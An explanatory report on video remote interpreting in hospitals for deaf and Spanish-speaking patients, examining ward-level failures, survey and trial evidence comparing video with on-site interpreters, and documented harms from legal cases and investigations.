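Neither deaf-blind patient's case involved a technical fault. Anyone who knew the patient was blind could have foreseen the problem. Staff may have been in the habit of bringing out the video for deaf patients without asking how each one communicates. The press release does not explain why it happened again a year later.

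### What the interpreter misses

When the camera is on the patient, the interpreter may not see the clinician's gestures. An interpreter who hears "press here twice a day" can at least ask where. But if the sentence seems complete without the gesture, the interpreter has no cue to ask. The patient may be looking at the screen instead of the clinician's hand, so nobody notices that the patient has missed part of the instruction.

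An interpreter notices poor sound at once and can ask the speaker to repeat. Interpreters for Filipino patients in Hawaii, interviewed for *Understanding Professional Medical Interpreters' Perspectives*, described echoes, poor connections and not being able to hear. They found heavy accents especially hard to follow over telephone or video. When several people are talking, an interpreter who cannot see who is speaking may also attribute a remark to the wrong person. A deaf patient cannot use the speaker's voice to catch the mistake, so a consultant's firm advice and a student's guess could look the same.

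Interpreters in the literature reviewed by Rivas Velarde and colleagues thought they were better in person at noticing when a patient had not understood. They also valued the time before and after an appointment, which they used to prepare. Video has changed these interpreters' work, and some may simply prefer the older arrangement. But their claim about noticing confusion is plausible, because a patient's confusion often shows after the doctor has turned to go, when a video interpreter is about to disconnect.

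### When nobody calls an interpreter to the room

Any of these failures is tolerable if someone notices it quickly and gets a better service, usually an on-site interpreter for a deaf patient. Bethesda relied on the bedside nurse to judge whether the machine was working. If it wasn't, technical staff might try to repair it. If they couldn't, the nursing supervisor had to ask the administrator on call or the risk manager for authority to hire an on-site interpreter. The policy named an agency to call.

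A nurse can see that a screen is black, but only a signer can judge whether a slightly blurred picture is readable. The hospital had therefore left that decision to someone who could check it only by taking the patient's word.

Jacqueline Gluckman came to Bethesda on 7 October 2011 for a needle test of her shoulder, to find out whether she still had a staph infection. She testified that the video did not work "at all" that day. The hospital declined her request for an on-site interpreter and rescheduled the procedure for 11 October. Postponing a non-urgent test is defensible, and arguably better than doing it with written notes. It also gave the hospital four days to book an interpreter, so short notice was no longer an excuse. When she came back, staff used the video again, for nearly seven minutes. She said the picture was blurry and "no good".

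Bethesda also had a decent case. Gluckman reads and writes very well, lip-reads, and uses a videophone at home. The test was at least her third of its kind after surgery, and she did not identify anything specific that she had failed to convey or understand. She later returned for 16 physical therapy sessions, two of them with video, and reported no problems. The doctor who performed the test did not remember her, but said that he had never been unable to communicate with a deaf patient at the hospital. His statement is weak evidence, because a doctor who does not sign would often not know that communication had failed.

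Bethesda's fallback worked very well in July 2013, when John Donofrio's wife, Carolann, came to the emergency room with a rapid heartbeat and staff could not get the video going. An on-site interpreter arrived at four in the morning and stayed until nine, and a second took over until five in the afternoon. Dorothy Kerr, the nursing supervisor, recalled needing an on-site interpreter twice when the video failed, and both times she asked permission and got it. The judge found no evidence that a senior official had ever refused such a request. The requests that failed seem to have failed before they reached a senior official, when a patient asked a nurse and the nurse said no or brought the machine back.

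This also helps explain why managers thought the service was working. Every complaint about video was supposed to reach Ritson. He knew of one technical issue, in August 2014, and of six or seven patients who had not wanted to use video in 2011 and 2012. Kerr knew of no complaints beyond her two incidents. Yet the judge found evidence that ward staff knew patients were failing to understand.

Several things probably kept complaints from reaching managers. Patients complained to nurses, and a nurse who has refused a request may feel that the matter is closed. The hospital's policy set out when to contact a supervisor for a different service, but the passage that the judge quoted has no step for reporting a bad session that staff got through anyway. A deaf patient also needs an interpreter to complain to a manager. The records that managers might have checked listed completed calls and signed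 consent forms, and recorded patients as having understood. The six or seven refusals that Ritson knew of were his best clue, because patients who turn a service down have often tried it before. One of the Baptist patients had begun refusing video because of her or his earlier experience with it.

There could also have been few complaints because there were few serious problems. The patients' own expert called video "a wonderful tool when used wisely and responsibly", and staff at Bethesda used it for years with many patients. The six cases can't establish how often it failed, but they do show that Ritson's low count was a poor measure, since none of the complaints these patients described had reached him.

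The gap between ward and management also mattered in court. The judge dismissed all six patients' claims, partly because no official with the power to approve an on-site interpreter had known about their problems. But the appeals court revived Sunderland's and Gluckman's claims in 2017.

Interviews at another Florida hospital suggest that refusals at ward level are not peculiar to Bethesda. *Emergency department patient‐centred care perspectives from deaf and hard‐of‐hearing patients* (James, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with four ASL users who had been to the emergency departments of a large academic medical centre. One asked for an interpreter, and staff tried writing, video and speech before they agreed. When another asked for an interpreter, a nurse told her that she spoke fine. Patients' willingness to insist depended on how much pain they were in and whether anyone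 was there to back them up. That matches Bethesda, where Drumm got the machine after her daughter complained, and Sunderland's son did much of the asking for her. A patient who arrives alone and in pain is the least likely to get an in-person interpreter after a bad video session. The sample is small, and one of the four had a good experience with video, learning through it at discharge that she had pneumonia and asking what had caused it.

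Even a determined nurse may be unable to find an interpreter. Some patients in *Communication barriers for d/Deaf people with cancer*, a review of earlier studies, said that no interpreter was available or that the interpreter had to leave for another job. James and colleagues cite reports of patients waiting up to eight hours for an on-site interpreter in an emergency department. During that wait, a mediocre video link may be the best option available, so staff have a reason to repair it while the interpreter travels.

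### Which of these would better bandwidth cure?

Most failures on the ward happen because the hospital put the device in the wrong place, trained too few people, or left nobody responsible for checking that the patient understood. Equipment faults tend to get the attention because they are visible and a supplier can promise to fix them.

| Failure | Mainly a fault of | Would more bandwidth cure it? |
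|---|---|---|
| Device missing, locked away or in use | Organisation | No |
| Staff cannot start it | Organisation (training) | Only where the network is what blocks the call |
| Picture freezes or blurs | Equipment | Often, unless the wireless signal in that room is the weak point |
| Interpreter's hands out of frame | Organisation (nobody checks the picture) | No |
| Patient cannot look at a screen | Organisation (wrong service for the patient) | No |
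| Interpreter cannot see the clinician or separate the voices | Equipment (one camera, one microphone) | Only if the hospital adds a second camera or better microphones |
| Nobody calls an on-site interpreter | Organisation | No |

The division is not perfectly clean, because hospitals choose their equipment and a small screen is also a purchasing decision. Rivas Velarde and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 19.5 inches, far larger than a tablet, and report that screens of that size are often unavailable. They also describe a Canadian emergency department that overcame its technical problems fairly easily in 2020, and whose staff soon got used to the system. This suggests that hospitals can fix equipment problems with effort. The Canadian paper also calls the service a success for deaf patients, but it includes no evidence from the patients themselves.

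No one knows how common each failure is. *Access to Healthcare Services for the Deaf*, a review of reviews, found no information on deaf inpatients, who are the most likely to need an interpreter at unpredictable hours over several days.

A perfect network would have given Sunderland a clear picture for only about 70 minutes, the total time staff used video with her between 3 and 7 November. For the rest of those five days, she would still have had written notes, lip-reading, her son, and a doctor miming sleep.

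## How does video interpreting compare with an interpreter in the room?

Deaf patients mostly prefer an interpreter in the room, and more of them rate video as fair or poor than as good. Patients with limited English tend to rate a video interpreter about as highly as one in the room and well above one on the telephone. The evidence on deaf patients is weaker because nearly all of it is ratings and preferences, and no trial appears to have randomly assigned them to video or an on-site interpreter.

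### How deaf patients rate the video they get

Kushalnagar and colleagues ran what is still the largest survey, in ASL, between 2016 and 2018. Each question appeared as a signed video with English text, and the team had first tested the wording on deaf people with a high-school education or less. A survey in written English would have excluded many of the patients who most need interpreters. Of the 555 people who had used video interpreting in the previous year, 41 percent rated its quality "excellent", "very good" or "good", which the researchers counted as satisfied. The other 59 percent rated it "fair" or "poor" and were counted as unsatisfied.

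The paper does not separate "fair" from "poor", so it is unclear how many of the 327 unsatisfied patients had a useless session rather than one they could get through. It also gives no matching rating for on-site interpreters. Video would look bad if 80 percent of the same people had been satisfied with on-site interpreters, but only slightly worse than a mediocre service if 50 percent had been.

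Respondents also said whether they felt video would interfere with telling the doctor about their health. About 51 percent of those who said no were satisfied, against 26 percent of those who felt that it would interfere, so the first group was about twice as likely to be satisfied. The paper describes them as three times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio (2.9, adjusted for age, education, gender, race and having a regular provider), which exaggerates the difference here.

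Those percentages depend on correcting an apparent error in the paper, whose table of answers seems to have the "yes" and "no" labels reversed. As printed, 171 satisfied and 166 unsatisfied patients said that video interfered, while 57 satisfied and 160 unsatisfied patients said that it did not. This would mean that patients who felt interference were more likely to be satisfied, which contradicts the paper's text. With the labels swapped, the odds of satisfaction are 171 to 166 for patients who felt no interference and 57 to 160 for those who did. The ratio of these odds is 2.89, almost exactly the published figure. The swap also lowers the share of patients who felt interference from 61 percent to 39 percent.

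The reasons behind the 39 percent are unclear. Patients may have distrusted the interpreter, struggled with the picture, or disliked having a stranger listen at all, and the researchers say more work is needed to separate the interpreter's effect from the technology's. Patients may also have said that video gets in the way because they had just had a bad session.

Recruiting through deaf organisations may also have skewed the sample towards graduates, since nearly half of the video users had a college degree. Of the graduates, 36 percent were satisfied, compared with 49 percent of those with a high-school education, so too many graduates would make video look somewhat worse than it was. However, the difference by education was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. The survey did not record whether patients had chosen video or had to accept it. The answers also predate the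 pandemic, when hospitals and patients got a great deal of practice with video calls.

### What deaf patients would choose

Kushalnagar and colleagues asked people which kind of interpreter they would choose, but mentioned only "low preference scores" without giving figures. The figures other researchers cite come from a much smaller study in Illinois. *Healthcare Providers' and Deaf Patients' Perceptions Toward Video Remote Interpreting* (Yabe, 2021) surveyed 41 deaf or hard-of-hearing patients and 26 health professionals who had worked with such patients. For critical care, such as emergencies, cancer treatment and recovery from surgery, 35 patients preferred an on-site interpreter and 2 preferred video. For colds, follow-up visits and repeat prescriptions, 26 preferred on-site and 6 preferred video. In each case, the rest had no preference.

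The professionals agreed 20 to 1 about critical care but split 11 to 10 over routine care. An oral surgeon said in an interview that video is awkward when the dentist's hands and arms are over the patient's face. Others liked video for routine visits because it was already set up and on-site interpreters were often unavailable. One deaf patient would also accept video for a blood pressure check or a prescription refill, where everyone knows what will happen.

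Yabe could not afford to produce the survey in ASL, so the patients who took part had been to college or held professional jobs. They probably coped better with a bad video session than most deaf patients would, since they could use written English instead. Even so, nearly all of them wanted an interpreter in the room for serious care.

Later reviews have added less than one would expect from how many there are. The 2022 review by Rivas Velarde and colleagues lists Yabe's study as finding that patients and professionals preferred video for non-critical care. Yabe's figures show that patients preferred an interpreter in the room for such care, by more than four to one. The review of reviews, *Access to Healthcare Services for the Deaf*, describes video as less acceptable to deaf patients, but it cites only one study of critical and non-critical care, which is evidently Yabe's. Of the 51 papers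 that Rogers and colleagues collected for their 2025 review, only seven were purely quantitative.

*Communication Methods Between Physicians and Deaf Patients* (Hapuhinne and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies and ranked patients' preferences, with on-site interpreters first, followed by writing, lip-reading and then video. Video's place below writing is surprising, given how badly notes serve many ASL users. In another study, which Rivas Velarde and colleagues summarise, ASL interpreters thought that many deaf patients considered video better than notes or lip-reading when no on-site interpreter was available. Perhaps patients who read English well prefer writing because it is more reliable than video. A North Carolina survey in the same review found that technical problems were among the most common barriers with video, so some of the dislike may fade as connections improve.

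### The one randomised trial in sign language

The first randomised trial of sign language interpreting by video, *Video Remote Sign Language Interpreting and Health Communication for Deaf Patients* (Rivas Velarde, Izquierdo Martinez and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. The trial recruited 210 deaf adults in Bogotá, Colombia, for a routine preventive check-up. At the appointment, each patient drew a sealed envelope that decided how they would communicate. For 108 patients, an experienced interpreter appeared on a 32-inch screen. The other 102 communicated as they normally would, such as through notes, lip-reading, or an interpreter they had arranged themselves. Afterwards, each patient answered 13 questions in Colombian Sign Language about the doctor, on a four-step scale from "no" to "yes".

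An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the video group gave higher ratings. If the 95 percent interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no difference.

| Question about the consultation | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor involved the patient in decisions | 2.49 | 1.48–4.19 |
| Doctor examined the patient thoroughly | 2.19 | 1.17–4.08 |
| Doctor encouraged the patient to talk | 1.90 | 1.13–3.18 |
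| Patient received all necessary information | 1.90 | 1.12–3.21 |
| Doctor explained pros and cons of treatment | 1.69 | 0.97–2.94 |
| Patient had confidence in the doctor | 1.65 | 0.98–2.77 |
| Patient felt understood | 1.60 | 0.94–2.72 |
| Doctor was easy to understand | 1.46 | 0.86–2.47 |
| Doctor was reassuring | 1.43 | 0.81–2.55 |
| Doctor did not interrupt | 1.35 | 0.79–2.30 |
| Doctor checked that the patient understood | 1.33 | 0.79–2.23 |
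| Doctor listened carefully | 1.30 | 0.75–2.25 |
| Doctor answered the patient's concerns | 1.30 | 0.75–2.25 |

The researchers concluded that video alone is not enough to ensure good communication. That is fair, but all 13 ratios favour video, and the trial was too small to detect modest improvements reliably. The team chose its size to detect a gap of 20 percentage points, according to the protocol, *Video Remote Sign Language Interpreting in Health Communication for Deaf People* (Rivas Velarde, Izquierdo Martinez and colleagues, 2024). But testing 13 questions will sometimes produce a difference by chance, and only the result on decisions would survive a strict correction for that. Video probably helped, but the trial can't show precisely how much.

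The doctor was not clearly easier to understand, which is the weakest part of the result because helping patients understand is an interpreter's main job. Some patients in the comparison group had arranged their own interpreters, which would have narrowed the gap. The researchers also point to low health literacy and to mistrust of interpreters in Colombia, which does not require interpreters to prove their competence. Even with perfect interpreting, a patient may not understand a doctor who explains badly.

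The conditions were much easier than those on a US ward. The screen was large, the visit was not urgent, and the researchers excluded people with other impairments that affected their signing. The trial also did not include a group with on-site interpreters. According to the protocol, such interpreters are mostly unavailable, even in rich countries, so a comparison with what patients usually get is more useful. That makes sense for Bogotá, but a US hospital that can book an on-site interpreter learns little from the trial about whether to use video instead. The hospital also cannot assume that every deaf patient wants an interpreter in the room. The same team found that some people in close-knit deaf communities in Colombia prefer video because it feels more private.

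### Trials in spoken languages

Researchers have gone further with spoken languages, mostly Spanish. In one trial, 1,201 Spanish-speaking parents who brought a child to a Denver emergency department were randomly assigned a telephone interpreter, an on-site interpreter or a bilingual doctor. About 95 percent of parents in each group described the child's diagnosis correctly, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Because nearly all the parents got the diagnosis right, this measure could not show much difference between the methods. The telephone interpreting company paid for part of the study, though that need not have affected the result.

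A later trial by Lion and colleagues enrolled 249 Spanish-speaking families in an emergency department and compared video with telephone interpreting. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of studies, reports that 74.6 percent of parents in the video group could name their child's diagnosis, against 59.8 percent in the telephone group. Both figures are far below Denver's 95 percent, which suggests that the two trials scored the answers differently. Another review, *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety*, reports that video also cost more.

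Some of video's advantage may have come from staff using it more often. Lion's team later reported, in *A sequential, multiple assignment randomized trial comparing web-based education to mobile video*, that families in the video group had more professional interpreting overall. But half of the interactions the team recorded had no professional interpreter, and 43 percent of clinicians had trouble getting one. In recordings of 50 of the families, summarised by NEJM Clinician, staff used a professional at least once in 95 percent of video visits and 86 percent of telephone visits. Nurses seldom used one, and neither did staff during high-risk activities. Both groups therefore spent much of the visit without the professional interpreting that the trial was comparing.

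Fewer studies compare video directly with on-site interpreting. The review that reports Lion's figures also describes an Australian study by Schulz and colleagues, in which 58 percent of patients thought the two were equally good. Sixteen percent thought video was better and 24 percent thought it was worse. Eighty-two percent preferred video to the telephone, and 3 percent thought video was worse.

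Gany and colleagues compared on-site interpreters, who waited for the speaker to pause, with remote interpreters, who spoke at the same time as the speaker. Satisfaction with communication did not differ significantly between the groups, according to the systematic review *Strategies to Improve Care in the Emergency Department for Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*. In another study in that review, patients and staff were much more satisfied with a trained on-site interpreter than with the usual service. But the usual service mixed telephone interpreting with relatives and bilingual staff, so the study can't separate the effect of the interpreter's presence from the effect of training.

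*Comparing remote and in-person interpretation experiences for clinicians and Spanish-speaking patients* (Rodriguez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) covered 303 patients and 19 clinicians at Californian community health centres. According to a summary by Hanna Interpreting Services, a company that sells interpreting, the patients were about equally satisfied with remote and on-site interpreters, while the clinicians preferred on-site ones.

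Hospital inpatients may feel differently from clinic patients. *Through the eyes of Spanish-speaking patients, caregivers, and community leaders*, an interview study about hospital stays, found that participants preferred on-site interpreters to virtual ones. On-site interpreters were hard to get, so relatives often interpreted instead.

The Austrian pilot by Kletečka-Pulker and colleagues has the highest ratings, with 88 percent approval. But those ratings came from clinicians, and only 37 percent of the staff surveyed at the start had ever used an outside professional interpreter, so most were comparing video with interpreting by a patient's relatives. The project also trained staff and interpreters beforehand and kept professionals on call for 16 hours a day, which is more than many hospitals manage.

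### Why the two groups answer differently

Part of the difference comes from what each group compares video with. Spanish-speaking patients can already talk through an interpreter by telephone, and video lets them see the interpreter as well. Deaf patients who sign can't use the telephone service, so they compare video with an interpreter in the room, and they lose the conversation whenever the picture freezes.

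The studies also differ in who needed the interpreter. In the Lion and Denver trials, it was a parent rather than the patient. A healthy adult sitting beside a child's bed can easily watch a screen or hold a telephone, so those trials provide little evidence about sedated or frightened adult patients, whatever language they speak. This difference may partly explain why Spanish-speaking inpatients preferred on-site interpreters.

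Many of the favourable ratings also come from clinicians. A doctor hears fluent English whether the interpreter is on a screen or beside the bed, and may not notice that the conversation is worse for the patient. This could help explain why the professionals in Yabe's study were evenly split over routine care while the deaf patients were not.

### What nobody has measured

There appears to be no study of how accurately sign language interpreters convey medical information over video. Researchers could measure this by recording consultations and having people fluent in both languages compare what the doctor said with what the interpreter signed, and what the patient signed with what the interpreter said in English. The same interpreters would need to work both on site and by video, because otherwise a difference in accuracy might only reflect a difference in the interpreters' skill. Rivas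 Velarde and colleagues raised this problem in their 2022 review, noting that nobody knows whether patients who prefer on-site interpreters are comparing interpreters of equal skill.

Ratings are a poor substitute for such a test because the deaf patient can't check the English and the doctor can't check the signs. Kushalnagar and colleagues suggest that interpreters and patients may simplify their signs to cope with a tablet's narrow view. The patient and doctor might then both be satisfied with a conversation that had lost detail.

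Patients who rely on spoken-language interpreting can overestimate how well they understand. *Emergency department care experiences of patients with a migration history*, a systematic review, found that some patients reported better comprehension when relatives or other untrained people interpreted, but objective measures showed no matching improvement. Patients' opinions could also mislead in the other direction, since Deaf patients may dislike video and still receive accurate information through it.

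### Compared with no interpreter

For many patients, the realistic alternative to video was no interpreter. The same systematic review found that emergency staff often did not use a professional interpreter even when patients felt they needed one, sometimes because staff had overlooked the need. Karliner's *When patients and providers speak different languages* discusses a clinic where a clinician did not have the access number because the clinic had recently changed interpreting companies. The clinic also had no formal process for booking on-site interpreters in advance.

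In such places, any professional interpreter is likely to be an improvement. Kletečka-Pulker and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,146 visits to a US emergency department that linked professional interpreters to shorter stays and less unnecessary medication. Easier access can also lead clinicians to use professional interpreters more often, though the change is slow. *Language Access Systems Improvement Initiative* reports that after a primary care initiative to improve language services, clinicians used them in 66 percent of visits where doctor and patient did not fully share a language, up from 57 percent. Patients and clinicians liked video and found it convenient, but a third of those visits still took place without a professional interpreter.

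The Bogotá trial is the best evidence that video also beats improvising for deaf patients, and the video group did not give lower ratings on any of the trial's 13 questions. But improvising is the relevant comparison only when an on-site interpreter is out of reach. That may be true for the first few hours of an emergency at night, but it is rarely true of an operation scheduled a month ahead. One of the deaf patients Yabe interviewed, a 54-year-old woman, would accept video in an emergency but saw no excuse for it when the hospital had known about the visit in advance.

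## Were patients harmed?

Patients were harmed, though most of the documented harm was not physical. The best-supported cases involve patients who agreed to treatment they may not have understood, or who spent days in the hospital frightened and unable to ask questions. There is less evidence that care was delayed or based on wrong information, or that patients later avoided hospitals. No investigator or court in the cases below traced a lasting physical injury to video interpreting.

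None of these accounts rests on a trial verdict. Most of the cases ended in settlements, in which hospitals usually admit nothing. Some accounts are only the patient's allegations. Others are better evidence because they come from investigators who interviewed staff and read the records.

### Consent without understanding

Late on 15 July 2015, a 50-year-old deaf woman named Julie Hay came to the University of Vermont Medical Center in Burlington after a heart attack. The hospital admitted her within an hour, and she stayed for three days. She and her son kept asking for an on-site interpreter but never got one. In total, she spent 22 minutes signing with a remote interpreter, according to VTDigger's (2017) report on the findings of the Vermont Human Rights Commission, a state agency that investigates discrimination.

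Those 22 minutes had to cover a heart attack in a patient who also had Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia. Sandra Sunderland, the heart attack patient at Bethesda, had about 70 minutes over five days. The lack of an on-site interpreter on the first night is understandable, since few hospitals could get one at midnight. But the next two days were a Thursday and a Friday, and the hospital employed a coordinator who was a certified ASL interpreter.

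Hay also underwent a procedure during her stay, but her doctor was unable to confirm to state investigators that her consent had been informed. This does not establish that she was unable to consent or did not consent, since the doctor may have explained the procedure adequately and failed to document it. Still, a hospital should be able to show how it obtained consent from a patient who does not speak English.

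In May 2017 the commission decided unanimously that Hay had legal grounds to pursue a discrimination case, and wrote that staff had "a surface-level understanding of deaf people and deaf culture". The hospital agreed that it had not communicated with her as well as it should have, and apologised. By then it had changed its interpreter policy, arguably for the worse. The 2016 version asked patients who preferred an on-site interpreter to contact the hospital before leaving home or on the way to the emergency department, which would be hard for someone having a heart attack.

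The federal agreement that followed, HHS's *Voluntary Resolution Agreement*, concerns two other deaf patients, who visited the hospital in 2013. Under its terms, the hospital does not admit that anyone suffered an injury. The hospital settled similar complaints before the state commission at the same time, according to the Justice Department's *University of Vermont Medical Center Agrees to Resolve Joint Investigation*, and VTDigger counted Hay's among the cases covered.

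In a second case at the same hospital, a patient consented to surgery without a video interpreter. Maria Ester Gutierrez, a Spanish speaker from Argentina with breast cancer, needed emergency abdominal surgery in January 2019. Her daughter told staff it would be better to have an interpreter, but ended up interpreting the consent forms herself. She left out the risks, including death. The Vermont Human Rights Commission's *Final Determination* (2022) found reasonable grounds to believe that the hospital had discriminated against Gutierrez. The hospital denied failing to communicate effectively with her.

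Patients with limited English often give poorly informed consent, whatever interpreting service they use. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* describes a US study in which a hospital put interpreter telephones at the bedside. The share of patients who gave adequately informed consent, meaning they understood the reasons for the operation and its risks and had their questions answered, rose from 29 percent to 54 percent. Nearly half of the patients still fell short of that standard, and English speakers did better.

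### Delay and wrong information

George Lareau, a deaf man who made several complaints about the Vermont hospital, told VTDigger that he went to its emergency department in 2010 with a blood clot in his upper arm. He said that nurses struggled to get the video machine working, that he waited six hours for treatment, and that a visit of an hour or two became an overnight stay. He did not describe any lasting injury from the delay.

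A deaf man alleged that the remote interpreting he was offered at Parkwest Medical Center in Tennessee did not work well enough for him to understand why the hospital had admitted him, his treatment plan or his discharge instructions, according to Insurance Journal's *Covenant Health in Tennessee Settles ADA Action by Justice Department* (2022). A patient who misunderstands discharge instructions may take the wrong dose or miss a warning sign at home, but the article does not report that this man did.

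The clearest example of wrong information also comes from Gutierrez's case. In January 2019 her oncologist explained through an interpreter on an iPad that a cancer medicine would take three months to show an effect. Gutierrez heard that she had "three months of life". She began to cry, and her daughter spent several days persuading her that the doctor had not said that. The oncologist told the state investigator that she had not known about the misunderstanding. The investigator accepted the family's account, and the hospital's records show that Gutierrez had an iPad interpreter that day. There is no recording, so it is unclear whether the interpreter chose the wrong words or Gutierrez misheard.

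In a telemedicine appointment in 2021, the same oncologist held a phone with an interpreter on the line up to the microphone. Gutierrez could not make out a question about her medicine's side effects, even after the interpreter repeated it. Her other daughter, who was in the next room, heard the doctor say that they would skip the question and stepped in to interpret.

### Distress and isolation

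Investigators' firmest findings of harm concern distress. A deaf woman was in PeaceHealth Southwest Medical Center in Vancouver, Washington, from 20 to 23 March 2020 without a sign language interpreter. She could not understand why she was in hospital or what treatment the staff were suggesting. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ and Vancouver, Washington, hospital resolve allegations of Americans with Disabilities Act*, the settlement agreement states that the lack of an interpreter violated the ADA and caused her significant emotional distress. The department does not mention a failed video session, so her case is evidence about going without an interpreter rather than about video interpreting.

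In April 2021, the University of Washington Medical Center – Northwest tried video interpreting for a deaf surgical patient, but it was ineffective, and staff failed several times to communicate effectively with her before, during and after the operation, Shoreline Area News (2023) reported.

Gutierrez woke from her emergency surgery with six people holding her arms and legs, none of whom could talk to her. Staff eventually ran to get her daughter from the waiting room. At MultiCare, another health system in Washington State, staff relied on relatives to interpret for two deaf-blind patients before and after surgery. One of these relatives, a patient's wife, was herself deaf and visually impaired, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and U.S. Health and Human Services settle claims*. The settlement compensated the relatives as well as the patients.

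Having to fight for an interpreter while ill also causes distress. Some deaf patients in the studies that Rogers and colleagues reviewed called the experience traumatic. Others felt anxious during shift handovers and doctors' bedside discussions because they could see people talking about them but could not follow.

The closest thing to physical harm caused by the equipment itself is a minor, alleged incident. Lareau said that after a motorcycle accident in 2013, a nurse handed him an iPad and asked him to hold it up with his injured arm, which was bleeding and had a hairline fracture. He signed with the other hand. The remote interpreter asked whether he was all right but could not take the tablet from him.

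### Staying away afterwards

Hay's lawyer said Hay was afraid to go back to the Vermont hospital because "they're not going to tell me what's wrong with me". Rogers and colleagues found that distress and lost confidence could make deaf patients reluctant to deal with healthcare providers.

Avoiding care is the least documented of the four harms. Hay's lawyer reported her fear, but there is no record of whether she later avoided treatment. Lareau and Gutierrez were unhappy but kept going back. Lareau returned to the same hospital for years, for himself and with his elderly father, and pointed out that he couldn't take his business elsewhere as he could with a shop. Gutierrez stayed with the hospital until she moved back to Argentina in 2021. No study appears to have examined whether deaf patients postpone care after a bad video session.

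### How often do interpreting errors matter?

Researchers have measured the risk from interpreting errors mainly in spoken languages. In *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012) analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 errors and judged that 18 percent, such as confusing tablespoons of medicine with teaspoons, could have affected the child's care. The table gives the shares Flores reported in Physician's Weekly.

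| Who interpreted | Visits | Errors with potential clinical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 20 | 12% |
| Untrained person, such as a relative or bilingual employee | 27 | 22% |
| Nobody | 10 | 20% |

Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2 percent of their errors were potentially consequential. Those with less training made a median of 33, with 12 percent potentially consequential. Multiplying these figures gives, very roughly, one potentially consequential error every four visits for the better-trained interpreters and four per visit for the others.

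Across all the visits, there were about six potentially consequential errors per child. If even one in twenty had caused an injury, these departments would have injured a child in about every third or fourth visit, and somebody would have noticed. Most such errors must be caught or turn out not to matter.

*The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* describes an earlier study of 13 visits by Flores's team, in which interpreters left out questions about drug allergies and one told a mother to put an antibiotic meant for an ear infection into the child's ears. The review also describes a study of adverse events in US hospitals by Divi and colleagues. Almost half of the events involving patients with limited English caused physical harm, compared with 30 percent for English speakers. Language barriers may make incidents more dangerous, but staff may also overlook minor ones when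 the patient can't describe them, which would raise the proportion of serious events in the reports.

Unlike Flores's and Divi's studies, *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and Karliner, 2015) tested video interpreting, with Spanish-speaking patients. Professional interpreters made fewer clinically significant errors than untrained ones, whether they worked on site or by video, according to Medical Xpress' *Trained medical interpreters can reduce errors in care* (2015). This supports using video for spoken languages when the alternative is a relative. It is weak evidence about signing, where a frozen picture can remove part of the message however well trained the interpreter is.

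### Why an injury would leave no record

If the audio breaks up while a video interpreter is speaking and a patient goes home misunderstanding when to take a drug, the hospital will find out only if someone notices the mistake, connects it to the interpreting and reports it.

It is hard for patients to notice their own misunderstandings. Gutierrez's belief that she was dying was discovered because her bilingual daughter was in the room. A deaf patient who had come alone might have gone home still believing it. The clinician may not notice either, and the chart then makes the visit look normal. Staff wrote that Gutierrez "awoke from anesthesia without event", and John Donofrio's disputed chart at Bethesda recorded that a nurse had answered all his questions.

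Even if a nurse suspects an interpreting failure, there appears to be no standard category for reporting it. Hospitals generally sort incidents by what happened to the patient, such as a fall or a wrong dose, so a drug error caused by a frozen screen would probably be recorded as a drug error. Clinicians interviewed for *Beyond the report*, a study of incident reporting in maternity care, were unsure how to report communication risks for patients who did not speak English. One anaesthetist thought these patients' incidents might be under-reported.

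Hospitals miss most adverse events of any kind. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* puts the share that staff report at 4 to 50 percent, and *Patient safety in primary care* cites a study in which voluntary reporting missed 90 percent. If a hospital uses video with 300 deaf patients a year and one in 200 is injured because of a misunderstanding, there are three injuries every two years. If staff report a tenth of them, the hospital receives one report every six or seven years, and that report may not mention the interpreter.

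The interpreter is often the person most likely to realise something has gone wrong. *Cancer care disparities among patients with limited English proficiency* recommends training interpreters to report safety events, including near misses. This is easier for an interpreter on the hospital's staff than for one in a call centre who may never hear about the patient again. The Vermont hospital's records show that internal reporting can work. Its lead breast radiologist filed a report about an on-site interpreter who had made basic vocabulary errors during Gutierrez's mammogram, and whose language test score suggested she would cause misunderstandings. But the report followed a complaint by Gutierrez's daughter, who had noticed the errors herself.

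### Poor service or injury?

A sceptic could still say that the record shows poor service rather than dangerous care. Hay, the PeaceHealth patient and the deaf-blind patients at MultiCare mainly suffered from having no suitable interpreter rather than from a bad video link. Gutierrez's health still improved. The best-known catastrophe in the field did not involve video. A patient named Ramirez, whose case the Vermont hospital's interpreter coordinator uses as an example, became quadriplegic after a misunderstanding over one word led to the wrong diagnosis.

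Video interpreting probably hasn't regularly caused deaths or paralysis. Such injuries are hard to overlook, and families tend to look for a cause, so some cases should have surfaced in two decades of complaints and federal investigations. This argument is much weaker for less serious harm, such as a wrong dose or an avoidable return to the emergency department, because the reporting system would miss it. Investigators weren't looking for it either, since a violation of disability law depends on whether the patient could communicate and doesn't require a medical injury.

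The video machines also deserve some of the blame, along with the missing interpreter, because staff at a hospital that owns one can treat a request for an interpreter as already met. Barbara Prine, the lawyer for Hay and Lareau, said that each of her clients had asked for an on-site interpreter and "instead they got a machine that didn't work". She is an advocate, but Hay's 22 minutes fit that description better than they fit a hospital with no service.

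Complaints understate how many patients are affected. At Brattleboro Memorial Hospital in Vermont, one man's complaint led investigators to other deaf patients with whom the hospital had failed to communicate, according to the Justice Department's *Brattleboro Memorial Hospital Agrees to Settlement in United States Attorney’s Office’s Investigation*. MultiCare acknowledged that there might be more patients like the two who complained, and agreed to have an outside administrator search its records for them. But these searches count communication failures, so they don't show how many people were injured.

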